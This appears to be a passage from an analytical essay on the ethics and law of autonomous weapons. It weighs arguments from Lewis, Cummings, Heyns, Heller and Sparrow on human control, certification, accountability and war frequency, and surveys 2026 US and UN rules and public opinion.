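Larry Lewis argued in his 2018 report for CNA that the debate about autonomous weapons gives too much importance to the moment someone pulls the trigger. People often make that decision badly. Besides the misidentified civilians in Afghanistan, he cited the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003, in which friendly fire caused 17 percent of US casualties.

He credits earlier planning with much of the improvement in Afghanistan, so he wants people to control the whole targeting process, including target study, planning, testing and the choice of where to use a weapon. Armies could begin where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as underwater and in air defence, and learn from the results before trying harder settings. They should also compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack someone by mistake, since the outcome matters more than who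 made the last decision.

The argument is strong where people have more time and information at the planning stage, as they did in most of the cases he describes. Minab is a counterexample. If Albergotti's sources are right, the building was selected as a target well in advance, and analysts had years to study it and lawyers had a chance to object. Early judgment failed there because nobody added new information. A mistake at that stage is also especially dangerous because everyone involved later may take the target's status for granted.

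Lewis's proposal still holds after Minab, because he asks for better study of targets as well as earlier approval. The Decoder reports that checking the accuracy of the underlying intelligence was optional and that it is unclear whether anyone did it. Making that check compulsory would fit his approach well. But the case also shows that early control cannot replace a final check before the attack, because civilians can arrive after planning ends and someone must be able to stop the attack.

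Davidovic raises a different objection, that language-model agents could take over the early stages too. She imagines a commander asking which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. An agent detects a little blue in three camera feeds, matches it to the hostage's clothes and gives a probable answer. Other programs can then build on its interpretation. By the time a person approves the plan, the software has already done much of the judging that Lewis wants people to do.

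Davidovic concludes that, at least for the foreseeable future, nobody can justifiably use such agents to combine intelligence or manage a battle when lives are at stake, though she considers a ban unrealistic. Her objection is weaker where people have both the original footage and enough time to check the agent's work against it. Lewis anticipated part of her objection in 2018, when he urged governments to examine AI that helps to identify targets even if it never fires. Some lawmakers take a similar view. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons to mission planning.

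### Certifying the weapon instead of approving each attack

Cummings goes further than Lewis. She thinks "meaningful human control" is too vague to be useful, and that a pilot under stress with seconds to decide doesn't provide it. In 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Someone on a nearby radar plane had given the helicopters permission to enter the area, but the controller speaking to the fighters didn't know. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed.

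She proposes that people certify two things before an attack. A senior decision-maker certifies that the target is legitimate and specifies under what conditions. Engineers and the military certify that the weapon can identify such a target, respond to changes and follow the rules of engagement better than people would in similar circumstances. She thinks armies would be obliged to use a weapon that passes. She would also end US weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents, to give them a reason to test properly.

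Cummings cites the Tomahawk, the type of missile that hit the school in Minab, as a weapon that already meets the standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. She wrote that mistakes with such weapons happen only when people enter the wrong information or choose the wrong target. Minab seems to be such a case, so it supports her view of the missile but is evidence against relying on human certification of the target.

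Certifying a weapon that has to identify people or vehicles by itself is much harder. Cummings admits that engineers do not know how to test such systems for every important error or predict how they will behave in unforeseen conditions. Chapa told the September hearing that a small change in the input can produce a very different output from a statistical system, so a good result in one environment may mean little in another. A software update could also change the weapon after engineers have tested it. Supporting even a modest safety claim takes thousands of independent encounters, as calculated earlier.

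These are reasons to certify each version of a weapon only for a particular task and environment, and to withdraw the certificate when any of these changes. The target's certificate should expire as well. An annual deadline alone would not have been enough in Minab, where reviewers had repeatedly approved the same building. They would also have needed to obtain a new photograph for each approval.

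## Whether better results are enough

Suppose an autonomous weapon passes certification, and good records then show that it kills fewer harmless people than soldiers do. In a hypothetical year, soldiers kill 400 enemy fighters and 100 harmless people. The weapon would have killed the same 400 fighters but only 60 harmless people. Some critics would accept these figures and still refuse to use the weapon.

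### A fresh decision each time

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than a person. He wanted a human to "decide afresh" each time.

Heller replies that this treats a weapon as if it made decisions. In his view, the weapon only carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so people have already decided what kinds of person or object it will attack.

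That is clearly true of a sentry gun with a one-line program, but less clear for a learned classifier, because its designers may not know what rule it has learned. Even with a simple program, Heller's reply shows only that a person made a decision, not that anyone made a new one about the particular case. Someone who programs a weapon to attack scouts has decided about scouts in general, and may never have considered that a scout could be a six-year-old girl with two goats.

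The International Committee of the Red Cross states the objection more precisely. People who activate an autonomous weapon don't know exactly what it will attack, where or when, so they arguably don't intend each particular attack. Heller answers that armed forces have long used weapons and tactics like this. Since the early 1960s, helicopters have fired Mark 46 torpedoes that seek out any submarine within range. Soldiers also shoot at places where they suspect an enemy is hiding, to make him move or fire back.

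The torpedo is a weak precedent for a checkpoint. Military submarines hardly ever carry civilians, so a fresh decision would rarely change anything. Shooting at a suspected position is a closer comparison, but armies' long use of the practice doesn't make it right. More than 150 states have banned antipersonnel mines, simple weapons that kill without anyone choosing the victim, although their main reason was the harm to civilians.

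A fresh decision is useful if it catches facts that the program missed. But if the machine kills someone harmless because it missed such a fact, that death is already counted among the 60. A critic who still rejects the machine has to value the fresh decision even when it leads to 40 more deaths. Heyns may not have held this view, since he wrote in a 2013 report to the UN that there could be an obligation to use machines if they complied with the laws of war better than people.

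### Respect for the person killed

Robert Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves because they violate the respect that soldiers owe to the humanity of their enemies. This objection applies to the 400 fighters as well as the civilians, so a better record with civilians does not answer it. Other critics say that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to a data point.

Heller points out that the crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet doesn't know its victims either. He says most American drone strikes have targeted groups of men whose behaviour looked suspicious but whose names nobody knew. Sparrow himself concedes that a relationship of respect could exist between the officer who launches an autonomous weapon and the people it kills.

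This is a good reply to anyone who objects to autonomous weapons but accepts those strikes. It doesn't work against a critic who thinks the strikes were disrespectful too. That critic is consistent but has to condemn much of modern warfare, so autonomy is no longer the main problem.

Another version of the argument is that soldiers sometimes show mercy to an enemy they could lawfully kill, as one did at Anzio in Italy during the Second World War. Heller replies that the spared man might have gone on to murder prisoners, and that an army whose soldiers often refused to shoot would lose, which is bad if it is defending its country. Both points are fair, but they don't show that occasional mercy is worthless. Designers could also program some restraint into a machine, such as having it offer a chance to surrender, though it would not be acting out of pity.

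The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen focuses on how the victims feel, citing evidence from Yemen that people suffer more when they fear death from a drone. Heller notes that those drones had human pilots, so the evidence doesn't show that autonomy makes the fear worse. A victim usually couldn't tell whether a person or a program had fired the missile. Heller adds that some people might prefer an accurate machine that doesn't hate them. That is plausible, but he has no evidence of what people under attack would choose.

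How much the objection matters depends on whether respect is an absolute requirement or one consideration among several. Suppose that being killed by a machine adds a wrong equal to a fraction w of the wrong of killing a harmless person. If the machine kills K people in total and spares S harmless people whom soldiers would have killed, using soldiers is better when

w × K > S.

In the example, K is 460 and S is 40, so soldiers are the better choice if w is above about 9 percent. If the machine killed only 10 harmless people, that threshold would rise to 22 percent. Even a moderate concern for dignity could therefore rule out a machine that is somewhat safer than soldiers, but a much safer machine would be harder to reject.

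Sparrow seems willing to weigh better results against other ethical concerns. He accepts that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for autonomous weapons, whatever those concerns are. Daniele Amoroso and his colleagues hold that no technical improvement could override human dignity. Heller calls such views an article of faith that nobody can disprove. But his own view that saving lives matters more is also a moral premise, and people can test both premises against cases. For example, if 40 civilians would die if an army used soldiers but live if it used autonomous weapons, an absolutist has to explain to their families why the army should still use soldiers.

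Institutions also speak of moral limits. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes a warning that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

### Who answers for a mistake

Nobody can punish a machine, and critics worry that no person will answer for what it does, because the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander could each blame the others.

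Heller replies that anyone who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime is as guilty as someone who uses a rifle. Having many people involved can make a conviction easier. If a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several police officers, the commander who activated it may not have known it could do this, but a programmer who had seen the problem in tests could be guilty of aiding the crime. A court can also convict a commander for failing to prevent or punish a crime without identifying the subordinate who committed it, as long as that person was under the commander's control.

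Heller accepts that nobody would be guilty if an autonomous weapon failed in a way no one had foreseen. But the same is true of honest mistakes by soldiers. A soldier who kills a child because he mistakes a stuffed toy for a grenade has not committed a war crime, even if he was grossly careless. Heller therefore thinks the important question is whether machines or soldiers make more of these mistakes.

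Suppose soldiers carry out ten wrongful attacks and a court can convict someone for one of them, while machines carry out four and nobody is guilty of any. The share of attacks for which nobody is guilty rises from 90 to 100 percent, but the number of such attacks falls from nine to four. A family that wants justice for a particular death may care about the share, while people who could be attacked will care more about the number of attacks.

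Heller's argument is convincing for criminal law, but there are other kinds of responsibility. After an honest mistake, an army can investigate the soldier, retrain him or take him off checkpoint duty, and it can apologise and pay compensation. It could still do most of this after a machine's error if it named an officer responsible for each weapon before anyone activated it. If nobody is responsible for the result, that is partly because the army chose not to name anyone.

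Human approval doesn't guarantee accountability either. People approved the targets in Iran, but five months after the missile hit the school in Minab, a senator was still asking for the investigation's findings. Heller expects digital records to help investigators trace what an autonomous weapon did, but some drones leave no such records.

### Cleaner wars may mean more wars

The objection Heller finds most persuasive applies even if the weapon works perfectly. Democratic governments hesitate to go to war partly because voters dislike seeing their own soldiers die, so replacing those soldiers with robots makes war easier to start.

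He thinks critics have understated the problem. In experiments by Robert Johns and Graeme Davies, people in two Western countries were less willing to support military action when more foreign civilians would die. A weapon that spares civilians could therefore remove a second reason for restraint.

A weapon can make each war less deadly and still increase total deaths. Suppose a typical war kills 1,000 people, including fighters, and autonomous weapons would prevent 150 of those deaths. If they also made wars 18 percent more frequent, about as many people would die as before. The same could happen on a smaller scale. Suppose soldiers at each of an army's ten checkpoints wrongly kill five people a year, for a total of 50. If the army replaces these with 30 unmanned checkpoints that each wrongly kill two people a year, the total rises to 60.

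Heller still doesn't think this justifies a ban. If soldiers are kept in danger to discourage their leaders from going to war, the soldiers suffer when the leaders go to war anyway. A ban would also apply to a country defending itself, such as Ukraine. The same reasoning would count against high-altitude bombing, drones and even sniper rifles.

The first two replies are strong. The third shows that the problem is not new, but autonomous weapons could still make it worse. The main uncertainty is how much worse, since nobody has shown whether wars would become 1 percent or 50 percent more frequent. The experiments measured public support, not decisions to go to war, and they provide little evidence about governments that can ignore their voters. Robots could also prevent some wars by making a country harder to invade. The objection is therefore a serious reason for caution, but it can't settle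 the matter.

### A duty to use the safer weapon

The law could support the use of autonomous weapons. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol imposes a duty to take precautions, which extends to the choice of weapons. Heller concludes that a state would have to use an autonomous weapon instead of soldiers if it could reduce civilian casualties by doing so. Larry Lewis has also suggested that this duty may favour using a machine if it proves safer.

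That seems right in principle, but the duty would be narrower than it sounds. A precaution has to be feasible, so an army wouldn't have to use a weapon it doesn't have, or use it everywhere if it has only a few. The army also needs evidence that the weapon is safer where it plans to attack.

Most importantly, the army has to compare the autonomous weapon with every other feasible precaution, not just with soldiers who shoot. If the weapon would reduce the 100 wrongful deaths to 60, but a barrier or a remotely controlled robot would reduce them to 20, the same duty favours the barrier or the robot.

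### Why policing is different

In war, the 400 fighters do not count as mistakes. As Heller explains, soldiers may attack an enemy in uniform at any time, even if he is asleep, although the Red Cross committee's guidance would limit the force they use. Whether a machine may lawfully attack such a target therefore depends mostly on whether it can reliably recognise uniforms.

Police may kill only as a last resort, so they would have to justify all 460 deaths. A machine could correctly identify every armed man and still kill one unlawfully because it could have waited behind a wall. A machine that could hold the man's door shut would have an alternative to killing him that might be too dangerous for a person. Better aim and recognition are therefore much weaker arguments for autonomous weapons in policing than in war.

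### The rules in December 2026

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons, which it defines to include weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and sets up a review process for such weapons.

Nobody has clearly defined an appropriate level of judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). People also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. The definition matters because it excludes software that only recommends targets.

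In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put much of the directive into law and add detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapon worked as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

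A new database would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, though not the uneventful encounters that an error rate also requires.

International rules are at an earlier stage. In 2023, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, asked a group of experts to work out elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports growing support for basing negotiations on the group's draft. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), which questions whether states really agreed on how to describe these weapons.

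The report disappointed many supporters of a treaty. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, writes that it defined autonomous weapons but weakened the provisions on controlling them. 한겨레21, a Korean weekly, also reports in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that wording on human control disappeared from the draft. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), nevertheless considers the report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

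In November, a conference of the treaty's members had to decide whether to begin negotiations. Most states at first supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. On 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

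Løvold wants a treaty and considers this a failure. It does start work on international rules but leaves open what they will require and whether they will be binding, and any single state can block them. The table compares these texts with the US Justice Department's policy on force.

| Text | Human judgment | Level of performance | Search for alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Required, at an "appropriate" level | Review before use, but no maximum error rate | Only through the general laws of war |
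| Senate committee's draft | Required, with supervision and a way to stop the weapon | Realistic tests and few failures, but no comparison with soldiers | Only through the general laws of war |
| UN conference decision | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Justice Department's policy on force | Assumes that an officer decides | None set | Required: no force if a reasonable alternative appears to exist |

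A weapon could therefore satisfy the detailed American requirements without any software that looks for a way not to shoot.

### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

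Three uses were nonlethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. In every country, people rated the nonlethal uses higher on average, and the fully autonomous lethal system came last. Its average rating was still at least 4, the middle of the scale, in every country except the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

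General attitudes to AI best predicted support for its military uses. With other factors held constant, people who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher rated its military uses 0.45 points higher. People who were more willing to use military force were also more supportive. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no relation to support for the six uses as a whole, but it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system.

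People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers suggest that some people may fear AI because it is powerful and therefore want their own army to have it. They can't confirm this because they surveyed each person only once.

In the survey, many people had reservations about autonomous killing, but few populations rejected it outright. The results may overstate support for autonomous weapons in general, because the question described a defensive system. The survey also left out countries at war, such as Ukraine and Russia.

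Jungherr and colleagues did not ask whether people would change their minds if the machine killed fewer civilians. A follow-up survey could tell two groups that soldiers would kill 100 civilians, then tell one group that the machine would kill 60 and the other that it would kill 10. People who treat human control as absolute should answer the same way in both groups, while those who weigh it against lives should be more willing to accept the machine that kills 10.
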